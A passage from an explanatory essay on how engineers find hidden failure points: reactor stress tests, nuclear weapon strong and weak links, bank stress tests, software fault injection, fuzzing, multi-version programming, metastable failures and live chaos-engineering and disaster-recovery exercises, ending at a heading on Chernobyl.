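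Investigators can reduce both problems by studying near misses and successful responses as closely as accidents. Fukushima Daini, a plant about 12 kilometres south of Daiichi, also lost much of its cooling to the tsunami. One outside power line survived, and workers laid about nine kilometres of cable by hand to reconnect pumps. All four reactors reached cold shutdown within four days. The government committee's *Final Report* (2012) compared the two plants and found that Daini's staff had checked that another source of cooling water was ready before they stopped using the current one. At Daiichi's unit 3, operators had stopped a pump without securing a replacement. But Daini's staff had electricity and working instruments, so the comparison does not show that better decisions alone would have saved Daiichi.

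European grid operators already apply the method to events smaller than the Iberian collapse. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) traces how a broken wire on one line and then an unexpected fall in generation overloaded other lines. The Iberian panel also wanted operators to investigate every unexpected generator disconnection on ordinary days, because doing so could reveal bad protection settings without a blackout.

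Incident reporting rules still determine which near misses anyone sees. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the panel's chapter on classification, notes that Spain's voltage stayed more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scheme counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so a similar surge that died away without a blackout would not have counted as one.

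Successes also need to be examined thoroughly. If the drill pipe had been in the centre, the Deepwater Horizon's ram might have sealed the well, and the preventer would have been recorded as working in an emergency, even though one pod had a flat battery and the other worked only because a second battery had died. Investigators found these faults by recovering the preventer from the seabed and tracing its wiring, which an owner has little reason to do after a success.

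## Tests that raise the load until something fails

In a margin assessment, which regulators often call a stress test, engineers raise a load or hazard step by step, on paper or in a physical test, until the system stops doing its job. This lets them look for the failure point before an accident, whereas accident reports show where a system failed only after the damage.

The hospital generator stands half a metre above the ground. An engineer who checks it against its design basis asks whether it survives a half-metre flood, and it does. In a margin assessment, the engineer raises the flood level in ten-centimetre steps and finds that at 60 centimetres the switchboard floods and the whole hospital loses power. This is a cliff edge, a point at which slightly worse conditions cause a much worse outcome. The hospital can now consider moving the switchboard without first settling how likely a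 60-centimetre flood is.

The engineer can also assume that the generator has failed, without specifying why, and work out how long the hospital can run on its batteries. If they last two hours, that figure holds for a flood, wildfire smoke and causes that nobody has listed, provided the cause does not also damage the batteries.

### The European reactor stress tests

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident began, European Union leaders called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) and the European Commission agreed on a method that May. Fifteen EU countries took part, along with Switzerland and Ukraine.

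The assessment covered earthquakes, floods and extreme weather; the loss of electrical power, cooling or both, whatever the cause; and the management of a severe accident, in which the fuel is already failing. A separate group dealt with deliberate attacks, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'*.

Belgium's regulator, FANC, put terrorism back into its national version of the stress tests. Its *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011) required operators to assume that their defences failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". Operators had to assume the loss of the grid, then the ordinary backup generators, then any other backup source. They had to do the same for the sea, river or other place where the reactor sends its heat, and then assume the loss of power and cooling together. At each step they had to report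 how long the fuel would survive, where the cliff edges were (the points at which conditions would suddenly get much worse) and what might remove them.

The assumed starting conditions were deliberately bad. Each reactor was in the least favourable state its operating rules allowed, and all the reactors on a site were in trouble at once if a single cause could affect them all. No heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours, and no light equipment for 24 hours.

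Operators reported in October 2011 and national regulators in December. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the national reports and sent over 2,000 written questions. Teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited one plant. The results are in the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012).

### What the European reviewers found

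A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. For most European reactors, the worst of the assumed losses was a station blackout, the loss of all alternating current. The table shows how soon the fuel would exceed its safe temperature limits if nobody did anything.

| Reactor | Approximate time until the fuel overheats |
|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactors at power | 1 to 4 hours |
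| Pressurised water reactors open for refuelling, a few days after shutdown | 1 to 3 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactors | 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactors | More than 10 hours |

Countermeasures such as diesel-driven pumps could extend these times to more than 72 hours. The third row concerns a reactor that has already shut down. The reviewers were especially concerned about periods when operators had partly drained the cooling system, and recommended keeping them to a minimum.

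The operators and reviewers also assumed, on paper, that plants had lost power, and found obstacles that had little to do with the reactor. Some valves close when power is lost because designers had considered that position safe, but closing them can block the emergency route for cooling water. Electric turnstiles could keep staff away from valves they needed to turn by hand. Some plants had plenty of diesel fuel but needed electricity to pump it to the generators. Others kept their mobile equipment in fire stations that might collapse in an earthquake.

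The work on natural hazards was weaker. ENSREG had asked operators to assume higher and higher floods until they reached a cliff edge, but only a few countries did so. Many argued that a flood beyond the design basis was too unlikely to consider. Nearly half the countries had not formally assessed their earthquake margins and relied on general claims that margins existed. Britain's regulator, ONR (2011), also observed that its operators had so far concentrated on showing that they met modern design-basis standards.

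Every country completed the analysis when ENSREG told it to assume that power or cooling had been lost. But when operators had to decide how far to raise the assumed flood level, most relied on judgements of probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. The Stress Test Peer Review Board suggested that the short timetable was partly responsible. The board considered the stepwise method worthwhile wherever geography did not rule out a higher flood. Some countries that skipped the calculation still identified useful changes, such as raising the openings into protected rooms.

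### Changes after the tests

By April 2012 many operators had bought or planned to buy mobile generators and pumps. More than a third of European plants had also adopted the idea of a "hardened core", a small set of equipment, trained staff and procedures meant to keep basic safety functions going in conditions much worse than the design basis. The severity of those conditions was still undecided, and many reviewers wanted further study before Europe treated the idea as a standard.

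ENSREG agreed on an action plan in July 2012. Reviewers visited eight more stations, and countries published national plans to be examined at a workshop in April 2013, according to NS Energy. Large changes took much longer than small purchases such as pumps. France's regulator ordered EDF to give every reactor an additional protected diesel generator by the end of 2018, then extended the deadline to the end of 2020 because construction had fallen behind.

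Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that ageing and design faults were outside the scope. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, summarised two further complaints from the same study, that the tests had no pass mark and that the people conducting them were not impartial. The missing pass mark is easy to defend, because the purpose was to find out where each plant would fail. The complaint about ageing is more serious. A calculation that a pump's supports can withstand twice the design earthquake is wrong if the bolts have corroded. FANC's instructions referred to the plant as it stood on 30 June 2011, with inspections where necessary, but the peer reviewers acknowledged they could get only a snapshot of whether plants matched their documents.

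### Portable equipment for any cause

The American response to Fukushima, called FLEX, focused on restoring lost functions. In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for every reactor on a site to lose power and normal access to cooling water at the same time. NRC guidance has staff respond in three phases, starting with installed equipment, then bringing out portable equipment stored on the site, and finally using supplies from elsewhere to keep the reactors and fuel pools cool indefinitely.

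The portable equipment includes diesel-driven pumps, generators, fans, hoses, cables and satellite telephones. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, said the equipment would help plants respond safely to extreme events "no matter what the cause", according to Power Magazine. An early estimate put the cost at up to $2 million per reactor. In 2019 the NRC wrote the requirements into its general regulations.

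This approach is attractive because it may help with demands unlike any in the tests. Staff can wheel a pump to any of several connection points, which may lower the failure rate on those demands without anyone having to estimate how common they are.

The pump still has to survive the event, and somebody has to reach it and connect it. When the industry was choosing sites for its shared depots, one of its officials warned that a site with ideal transport links might be exposed to tornadoes or earthquakes, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2014), an American advocacy group, made a broader criticism in a briefing to the NRC, arguing that optimistic assumptions had turned the extreme events into "barely beyond design basis external events".

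In one example from the briefing, planners assumed that a cooling pump would switch to its backup water source in time to keep a pool inside the reactor building from overfilling. The group also wanted pumps that could work at both high and low reactor pressure, safer places to store them, and better monitoring of stored pumps, which could develop latent faults.

### The bombs at Goldsboro

Long before Fukushima, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, faced the problem of accidents nobody had listed. A weapon must not produce a nuclear explosion, whether it is in a crashed aircraft, a burning lorry or a collapsed building.

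In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* lists what happened inside one of them. The break-up pulled out the arming wires and activated a pulse generator. A timer ran down, a pressure switch closed and the batteries came on. Three of the four arming safety devices had operated as if in an attack. The fourth, a switch with "arm" and "safe" positions, stayed at "safe", and the unit that fires the detonators did not charge.

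Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo, which the writer Eric Schlosser later obtained. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) quotes Jones's conclusion that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones thought a short circuit could have operated the switch. He explained that the other devices had given so little protection because a B-52 that disintegrates in flight is likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion".

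The devices checked for signs of a deliberate drop, and the crash produced most of those signs. A single event therefore defeated three barriers that had looked separate. The last switch held, so Goldsboro could also count as a success for the design, but by the formula given earlier, one success in one trial cannot rule out a failure probability of 95 per cent.

### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's engineers began designing a different kind of safety device, the strong link, in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). Over the next two decades they developed three principles for using it.

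Isolation means keeping electricity away from the parts that could start a detonation. A tough barrier surrounds those parts, and the strong link is a gate in the barrier.

Incompatibility means that the gate opens only for a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Modern designs use one signal to show that a person intends to use the weapon and another to show that the weapon has followed its planned path. In a simplified example, the signal might be a series of 20 pulses, each long or short, which gives 2^20, or about a million, possible series. A damaged wire is likely to carry a steady or regularly repeating voltage, so designers can make an accidental match even less likely by choosing an irregular series.

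A hot enough fire will eventually destroy the barrier and the gate. The weapon therefore contains a weak link, a part that it needs in order to detonate and that fails permanently at a lower temperature. This principle is called inoperability. Suppose the weak link is a capacitor that fails at about 150 degrees Celsius, and the gate, or strong link, holds until about 590. As the fire gets hotter, the weapon becomes unable to detonate well before the gate can fail.

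An engineer using this argument needs to know only that the capacitor always fails first, not whether the fire started in a fuel tank or a hangar. Technicians can check this by heating samples of both parts until they fail, which takes far less work than reproducing every possible fire. Relying on testing alone would be impractical because American criteria from 1968 allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident, and supporting that figure by counting successes would take about three million simulated accidents.

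Sandia National Laboratories describes the aim as a predictable, safe response in the widest range of accidents, with the fewest assumptions about conditions in each. The design still assumes that both links heat up together, because a jet of flame on the strong link alone could make it fail before the weak link. Designers therefore place the links close together. Temperature tests also don't cover crushing or puncture, which need separate arguments.

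Weak links suit weapons because disabling a weapon makes it safe. A reactor still needs cooling during a fire, so its designers cannot use a weak link to shut the cooling down. They have to keep it running, which is harder to guarantee in conditions that nobody has described.

### How severe a test should be

With banks, we have an unusual chance to compare stress tests with what happened afterwards. In a typical test of a country's banks, economists imagine a recession, estimate how many borrowers would default and calculate whether the banks could absorb the losses. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many countries ran such tests with the International Monetary Fund, and the overwhelming majority concluded that their banks were robust.

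Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, examined 43 banking crises in 30 countries, beginning in 1974. For each one they built a simple model of economic growth from data available before the crisis. In its simplest form the model was

growth this quarter = constant + a × growth last quarter + error,

where *a* measures how strongly growth carries over from one quarter to the next. They took the worst negative error in the country's record as their stress scenario, applied it a year before the crisis and compared the resulting fall in growth with the real one.

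| Group of crises | Number | Scenario milder than the real crisis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 29 (67%) |
| Began before 2007 | 32 | 18 (56%) |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| Followed three years of high growth | 29 | 24 (83%) |
| Followed three years of low growth | 14 | 5 (36%) |

A scenario as bad as anything in the data was therefore too mild in two cases out of three. It did worst after several good years, when people are probably least inclined to imagine a severe recession. Real stress tests use more elaborate models, so these percentages are not their failure rates, but their designers also tend to judge what is plausible from the past. Before August 2007, the gap between two important short-term interest rates had stayed between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points. Alfaro and Drehmann think nobody would have accepted a scenario in which it rose above 3 points, as it did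 the following year. The 120 per cent voltage assumption behind many electrical standards set a similar limit.

One way to avoid this problem is to test without choosing a severity in advance. Bank supervisors can increase a bank's simulated losses until it fails, then ask what might cause losses of that size. ENSREG wanted operators to do the same with floods. But two of Alfaro and Drehmann's other findings also apply to these tests.

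The statistical relationship in the model broke down around the time of 28 of the 43 crises. Depositors withdrew their money, banks stopped lending to one another and governments intervened on a scale rarely seen before. A model based on calm years may therefore misjudge the point at which sudden failure occurs. Engineers face a similar difficulty when they calculate how a building will behave in an earthquake much stronger than any it has experienced, although the strength of steel is more stable than the behaviour of investors in a panic.

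Testers may also raise the wrong load. Most bank stress tests start with a weak or unstable domestic economy, but only just over half of the crises followed such a period. Some of the others started with losses on foreign assets. For those, simulating a harsher domestic recession would have made the test look stricter without bringing it closer to the real danger.

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, conclude that macro stress tests give poor early warning in calm times but can be quite effective in managing a crisis that has already begun. Alfaro and Drehmann recommend using the results to start a discussion about possible threats. For new scenarios, they suggest looking at fast-growing products and businesses with unusually large profits.

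### Paper margins and physical tests

A sceptic can object that a margin calculated on paper is only as good as the drawings and models behind it. The European stress tests give this objection some support. Operators had about five months, and FANC's instructions allowed them to use engineering judgement where studies were not ready. Even for familiar equipment, paper figures were sometimes far from the truth. Plants typically rated their batteries for one to three hours, but when some of them ran tests, they found that the batteries would last much longer, for example six to nine hours. That error was on the safe side, but a calculation that overlooked a damaged cell would overstate how long the battery lasts.

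Physical tests are expensive, and a paper assessment shows which of them are worth the cost. Suppose a plant's engineers calculate that after a blackout the batteries will last two hours, a crew will need three hours to connect a portable generator, and the fuel will overheat after four. The control room would then lose its instruments an hour before the generator is ready. If a discharge test shows that the batteries last six hours, the instruments would stay on until the generator takes over. If a timed rehearsal shows that the crew needs five hours, the fuel would overheat before the generator is connected, however long the batteries last. Both tests could change what the plant has to do, but measuring its eight-day stock of diesel more accurately could not, because even a 10 per cent error would leave more than seven days' supply.

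The engineers can rank only the items they thought to include. If an electric turnstile stands between the crew and the generator, the three-hour estimate may be wrong, and the quickest way to find out is to switch off the turnstile's power and send the crew along the route.

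## Fault-injection and other experiments on software

In a fault-injection experiment, someone deliberately causes a fault to see how a system responds. A small example is switching off a turnstile to see whether a crew can still reach a generator. Each trial at a power plant may take days to arrange, but a computer can run thousands of software trials overnight and repeat most of them exactly.

### How a fault-injection experiment works

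An engineer might use fault injection to test a program that reads the pressure in a tank over a network and closes a valve when the pressure passes a limit. The engineer first chooses a fault model, a description of what will go wrong, such as "the reading arrives five seconds late". The engineer then chooses where to inject the fault, here the link between the sensor and the program, and when, perhaps just as the pressure reaches the limit.

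The program runs twice with the same series of pressures, once normally and once with the delay. If the valve closes after one second in the normal run and after six in the delayed run, the program has only passed on the delay. If the valve never closes in the delayed run, the engineer has found a latent fault.

The comparison is fair only if the injected fault is the sole difference between the runs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied faults in the messages that AI programs send one another. They ran the clean runs through the same interception code as the faulted ones, but set it to change nothing. They also checked that each planned fault had reached its target, and marked it "not applied" if the run ended too early. Without this check, an experimenter can mistake a fault that never happened for one that the system survived.

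### Random characters on a noisy telephone line

On a stormy night in the 1980s, a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line, and the rain was adding stray characters to his commands. He was surprised that these characters crashed standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) followed this up with an experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called fuzz to produce random characters, and testing with random input is now known as fuzzing.

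"An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities" (1990) reports an experiment in which Barton Miller and two colleagues fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 programs, including editors, compilers and a mail program. They tested most of the programs on six versions of the Unix operating system, and one program on a seventh. A program failed if it crashed or hung. On each of the six versions, between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs tested failed. IBM's version had been tested commercially, but 12 of the 49 programs tested on it still failed.

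Many of the crashes came from programs that stored input in a fixed space without checking whether it fitted. Some came from error-handling code. A program for converting units detected arithmetic errors, but its error handler only added one to a count and returned to the faulty calculation, which failed again, endlessly. The characters "!o%8f" crashed the command shell. The shell could not find a matching command and put the characters into an error message, but the printing routine treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number that the shell had not supplied.

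The group repeated the work five years later in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) and found that a "distressingly large number" of Unix programs still crashed.

Miller and colleagues did not check whether a program's output was correct, so a safety program that received nonsense input, kept running and left the valve open would have passed their test.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A tester who wants to catch wrong answers as well as crashes needs a source of correct answers. One proposal was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions together and accept the majority's answer. Its advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986.

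Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared every answer with that of another version that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Version 3, from one university, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from the other, failed 936 times. These two failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent.

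About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. In one task, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Some students measured the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the second version failed only in cases where the first did too.

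A tester listing cases by hand could easily forget 180 degrees for the same reason the students did. Random cases exposed the mistake without anyone having to think of it, but only because a well-tested version supplied the right answers.

The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Cost had also limited interest in the method, since ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. The 1986 result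 is a reason to measure how often those versions fail together before relying on a vote among them.

### Error handlers that had never run properly

Large internet services spread their data and work over many computers, so that the loss of one should not stop the rest. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied why such systems still fail. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. They called 48 catastrophic, because all or most users lost normal access or their data.

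In 44 of the 48 more serious failures (92 per cent), the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it incorrectly. Only 25 per cent of the less serious failures involved incorrect error handling.

| What was wrong in the catastrophic failures | Share | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only recorded it | 25% | Reading the code |
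| The handler shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% | Reading the code |
| The handler contained a note that someone still had to write it | 2% | Reading the code |
| The handler failed whenever a particular part of it ran | 23% | Running every line of the handler once |
| The handler was wrong in a more complicated way | 34% | No simple test |
| Error handling was not the cause | 8% | |

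Simple checks would therefore have found the defect in 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. One of the unfinished handlers disabled a working cluster of 4,000 machines.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased. Errors that the software handled correctly never became failures, so they are missing from the data. The sample therefore cannot show how often error handlers fail, just as accident reports cannot show how often interlocks fail.

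Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program, Aspirator, that looks for the simplest of these mistakes without running the code. In nine systems whose developers already used good bug-finding tools, it flagged 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. Developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these by publication.

### Crashing a program between an action and its record

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how recovery code handles a crash that occurs after a program changes a support ticket but before it records that it has done so. When the program restarts, it can send the change again and risk making it twice, or assume that the change went through and risk losing it.

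The program in the experiment carried out requests from language models. Xu recorded the models' responses beforehand and replayed them, so the trials tested ordinary software. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, with ten classes of fault, including crashes at chosen points and failed writes to storage. The system that held the tickets kept its own record of every change, so Xu did not have to rely on the crashed program's record of its actions.

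Each of the simpler designs made the same change twice in 117 of 200 trials involving a crash or a repeated request, while the full design never did. The full design gave each action a permanent identity so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, and after a crash it queried that system to find out what had happened. When Xu removed only this query, there were still no repeated changes, but after all 100 crashes that followed a change, the program could not determine whether the change had gone through, a failure that a test for duplicates alone would not have detected.

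The full design also had a weakness because it would not mark an action as finished without a secure record. When Xu caused faults in writing those records, 75% of trials ended with the action unresolved. Xu's paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and it covers one program on one machine at a time.

### Faults missing from the experimenter's list

Xu's ten classes of fault were listed before the trials began. An experimenter can inject only faults that somebody has thought of, but the dangerous fault may be one that nobody foresaw.

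Random generation only partly avoids this problem. Miller and colleagues did not have to think of the string "!o%8f" before finding out what it did, but whoever writes a random generator decides what it can vary. Fuzz, for example, could produce any string of characters, but it could not fill a disk or cut a network cable.

Random testing is also slow to find particular sequences. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 77 per cent of the failures needed at least two events, and in 88 per cent of those the order mattered. If a system can receive 50 kinds of event and fails after three particular ones in a particular order, a random series of three will match once in 125,000 attempts on average. If one of the events must also affect a particular block of data out of 1,000, the average rises to 125 million attempts. Testing that included random error injection had missed the failures in the sample.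 Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from an error handler and working backwards to construct the events that would make it run.

Another reply to the objection is that many different faults affect a program in the same few ways. A severed cable, a crashed server and a mistyped security rule can all prevent an answer from arriving. A tester who simulates a missing answer covers all three, along with unforeseen causes with the same effect. Other common effects are delay, corruption and overload.

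Zhou and colleagues disturbed the lower layers of a network in 3,780 runs and recorded what the receiving program saw. Different disturbances could produce the same visible fault, which is some evidence for the argument. But the same disturbance could produce different visible faults in different conditions, so a tester who simulates a bad connection only by delaying messages may miss faults in which messages are cut short.

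The list of effects can also be incomplete, as it was for the power supplies at Forsmark. Testers often disturb one link at a time, but several effects can occur together. For example, a flooded data centre may slow every link and corrupt a disk within the same minute.

The most evidence supports testing recovery code, whatever triggers it. In all but one of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the developers had checked for the error but responded to it incorrectly. They had therefore usually foreseen that something could go wrong at that point. An empty handler is useless whatever caused the error, and a tester can expose it by forcing the error artificially. This works only if the software detects the fault. A pressure sensor that freezes at a normal reading produces no error, so no handler runs.

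### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

An artificial fault that reveals an empty handler is useful even if it could never occur in service. But to measure how often a safeguard works, testers must inject faults that resemble real ones in kind and proportion, as with the test demands discussed earlier. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys how researchers have tried to achieve this resemblance, called representativeness, when the injected faults are programming mistakes.

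*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. The experiments tested whether each system's regression tests, which developers repeat after every change, would have caught the bugs that researchers inject. The tests consistently caught up to 72 per cent of them. Developers would probably have removed these bugs before release, so they poorly represent the bugs that remain in service.

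Injecting obvious faults can greatly inflate a monitor's measured detection rate. Suppose a monitor detects every obvious fault but only half of the subtle ones. If 72 per cent of the injected faults are obvious, it will detect 86 per cent of all the injected faults. In service, where only subtle faults remain, it will detect 50 per cent.

The share of unsuitable faults varies widely, so no single correction will suit every system. In the earlier *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) injected more than 40,000 faults into one database system and judged that 15 per cent would not have escaped testing. The 2013 paper proposes an automatic filter that removes the unsuitable faults. The filter makes the remaining set more realistic, but it cannot add a kind of fault that the injection tool does not produce.

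Some testers imitate a component's failure from outside, returning an error code or corrupting its data without changing the component's code. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella, Winter and colleagues, 2018) observed that this method had found weaknesses in fragile systems, but that it was unclear whether such errors represent the effects of real bugs.

Bugs that come and go are especially hard to imitate. They matter because many recovery mechanisms, such as restarting a program or retrying an operation, exist mainly to deal with them. *Emulation of Transient Software Faults for Dependability Assessment* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2010) found no earlier work on whether fault injection could reproduce them adequately. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 51 of the 198 failures did not occur every time, even with the right events in the right order. Some depended on such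 exact timing that adding one line of logging code could make the failure disappear.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

Developers fixed two of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues describe by making the handler retry. Retrying is sensible when one machine has a brief problem, but when thousands of machines retry at once, they can keep a system down after the original fault has gone.

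A hypothetical database can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a request gets no answer within a second, the sender tries again, up to a total of three attempts. A disk fault stops the database for ten seconds, by which time about 19,000 attempts are waiting. The disk then recovers, but the database needs 19 seconds to work through the queue, so every new request also times out and is sent twice more. The database now receives 2,100 attempts a second, more than it can answer, so the queue keeps growing and the database spends its time on requests that have already timed out.

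Nathan Bronson and colleagues named such events metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A temporary trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there. In this example, the overload can sustain itself if

normal requests per second × attempts per request > capacity,

which here means above about 333 requests a second. With 300, the retries add up to at most 900 a second, and the queue clears in a little over a minute. With 700, somebody has to turn away more than half of the users, or stop the retries, before the database can recover. Lexiang Huang and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to failures of this type.

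Tests of recovery code can miss these failures. Each retry handler in the example does what its programmer intended, so a test of one handler would pass. A small, lightly loaded copy of the database would also recover from the disk fault every time. Yuan and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce 98 per cent of the failures in their sample, which is a good reason to test on small copies of a system. But their sample came from databases of software bugs, which may not include overloads caused by correctly working code.

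Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the real cause, since many triggers can start it. Limiting retries therefore protects against triggers that nobody has listed. To find the loop by experiment, a tester has to inject a fault at a busy time and keep watching after removing it, because the clearest sign of the loop is that the system does not recover. The simulated users must also retry as real ones do, which is difficult when their software belongs to other companies. This is one reason some engineers inject faults into systems serving real customers.

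## Exercises on live systems

In a live exercise, people deliberately cause a fault, or rehearse a response to one, on a system in service. This puts customers at risk, but a test copy differs from the real system in ways its builders may not know about. The copy usually carries less traffic, its simulated users may not behave like real ones, and it includes only the connections somebody knew to include. It also often leaves out the staff who would have to deal with a real failure.

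### Chaos engineering at Netflix

Engineers at Netflix, the video streaming company, change its software and settings hundreds of times a day, so last month's test results may no longer apply. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the company's method of experimenting on the service while customers are using it. An early tool, Chaos Monkey, randomly picks virtual machines running the service and switches them off. It runs only in working hours, when engineers are available to respond.

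An experiment starts from a steady state, a measurement showing that the whole system is doing its job. Netflix uses the number of videos customers start each second, which follows a predictable pattern over the day. The engineers hypothesize that a particular fault will leave this number unchanged, and they try to disprove that hypothesis.

One example tests the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should start from the beginning. Engineers select a small percentage of users, divide them into two groups and make every request to the service fail for one group. If that group starts noticeably fewer videos than the other, the engineers have found a weakness while affecting few customers. They also watch more detailed measurements, such as response times, and may stop the experiment if these look wrong, even when customers can still watch videos normally.

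Netflix rents its computers from Amazon, so it cannot switch off a whole region of Amazon's data centres. In a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, its engineers act as if a region had failed and redirect that region's users to other regions. The exercise tests the redirection with real traffic, but it does not test whether anyone would notice a real failure in time.

An experiment limited to a few users can miss failures that occur only under heavier load. Suppose users send 5,000 requests a second. A cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90 per cent of them, and a database that can handle 1,000 a second answers the other 500. If engineers disable the cache for 1 per cent of users, the database receives 545 requests a second, which is well within its capacity. If the cache fails for everyone, the database receives all 5,000 and fails too. The experiment would have to include about 11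 per cent of users to bring the database to its limit.

### Google's staged disasters

Google's reliability engineers founded a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, by Google's Kripa Krishnan in Communications of the ACM, describes how, for several days each year, organisers break live systems while hundreds of staff take part. The organisers also stop some experts and managers from helping, to find out whether their colleagues can cope without them.

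In one exercise, the organisers simulated an earthquake near San Francisco by taking down a data centre that ran many of Google's internal systems. Some teams moved their services onto their own workstations, but these were in the head office, which the organisers had also disconnected. The login systems then failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, everyone went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

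These exercises exposed several other plans that had looked sound on paper.

| The plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Offices elsewhere take over emergency alerts | Redirecting the alerts depended on a system that the outage had affected |
| A backup system handles internal approvals | The system worked, but the people who could approve anything were all at the disconnected head office |
| Staff join an emergency conference call | Only one person found the instructions and the right call; in the next drill more than 100 did, but the line held only 40 |
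| A data centre buys diesel to keep its generators running | Staff could not find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card |

A test of the generators alone would have missed the problem with buying fuel. A software copy would probably have missed most of the other problems, because they depended on where people were and what they knew.

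The exercises have also caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Google therefore has experts from several teams review each test, which must come with a plan for undoing it. Staff in a command centre watch all the tests and can reverse them. The organisers excuse a service if its owners know it would fail, since breaking it would teach them nothing, but not because its owners are sure it would pass.

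### Black-start tests of power stations

After the Iberian blackout, several power stations failed to make a black start (a start without grid electricity). American rules require owners to test black-start generators at least once every three years. In the test, the generator has to start while cut off from the grid and energise a busbar. In 2017, staff of FERC (the US federal energy regulator) and other organisations began a study of nine volunteers from the electricity industry. Some of them ran wider tests, in which the generator also energised the power line to another station and supplied the electricity needed to start it.

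One participant found that its 13-kilovolt generator could not energise a transformer on the route. A transformer's steel core can stay strongly magnetised after the power is switched off. When the voltage returns, the new magnetism adds to the old, and the transformer may briefly draw several times its full-load current. The participant solved the problem by energising the transformer at about 4 kilovolts. The basic test does not include the transformer, so it could not have revealed the fault.

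The order in which staff close the switches can matter as much as the equipment. In the September 2016 blackout in South Australia, one generator started but could not energise the next station. In earlier tests, staff had connected the two stations before starting the generator, so the voltage across the transformers rose gradually. During the blackout, they connected the stations after the generator had reached full voltage. The transformers drew a surge of current, a circuit breaker tripped, and attempts to close it again failed.

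For a wider test, operators have to disconnect part of the network, which may cut off customers. Some owners of the second station refuse to take part because nobody would compensate them for damage. Emissions rules limited one participant's gas units to about two hours of running per test. FERC's study concluded that the costs of compulsory wider tests outweighed the benefits, and that compulsion might discourage owners from offering black-start generators. It recommended the tests only where feasible. The routes that are hardest to isolate, such as those through cities, will therefore probably remain the least tested.

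### The test that destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl

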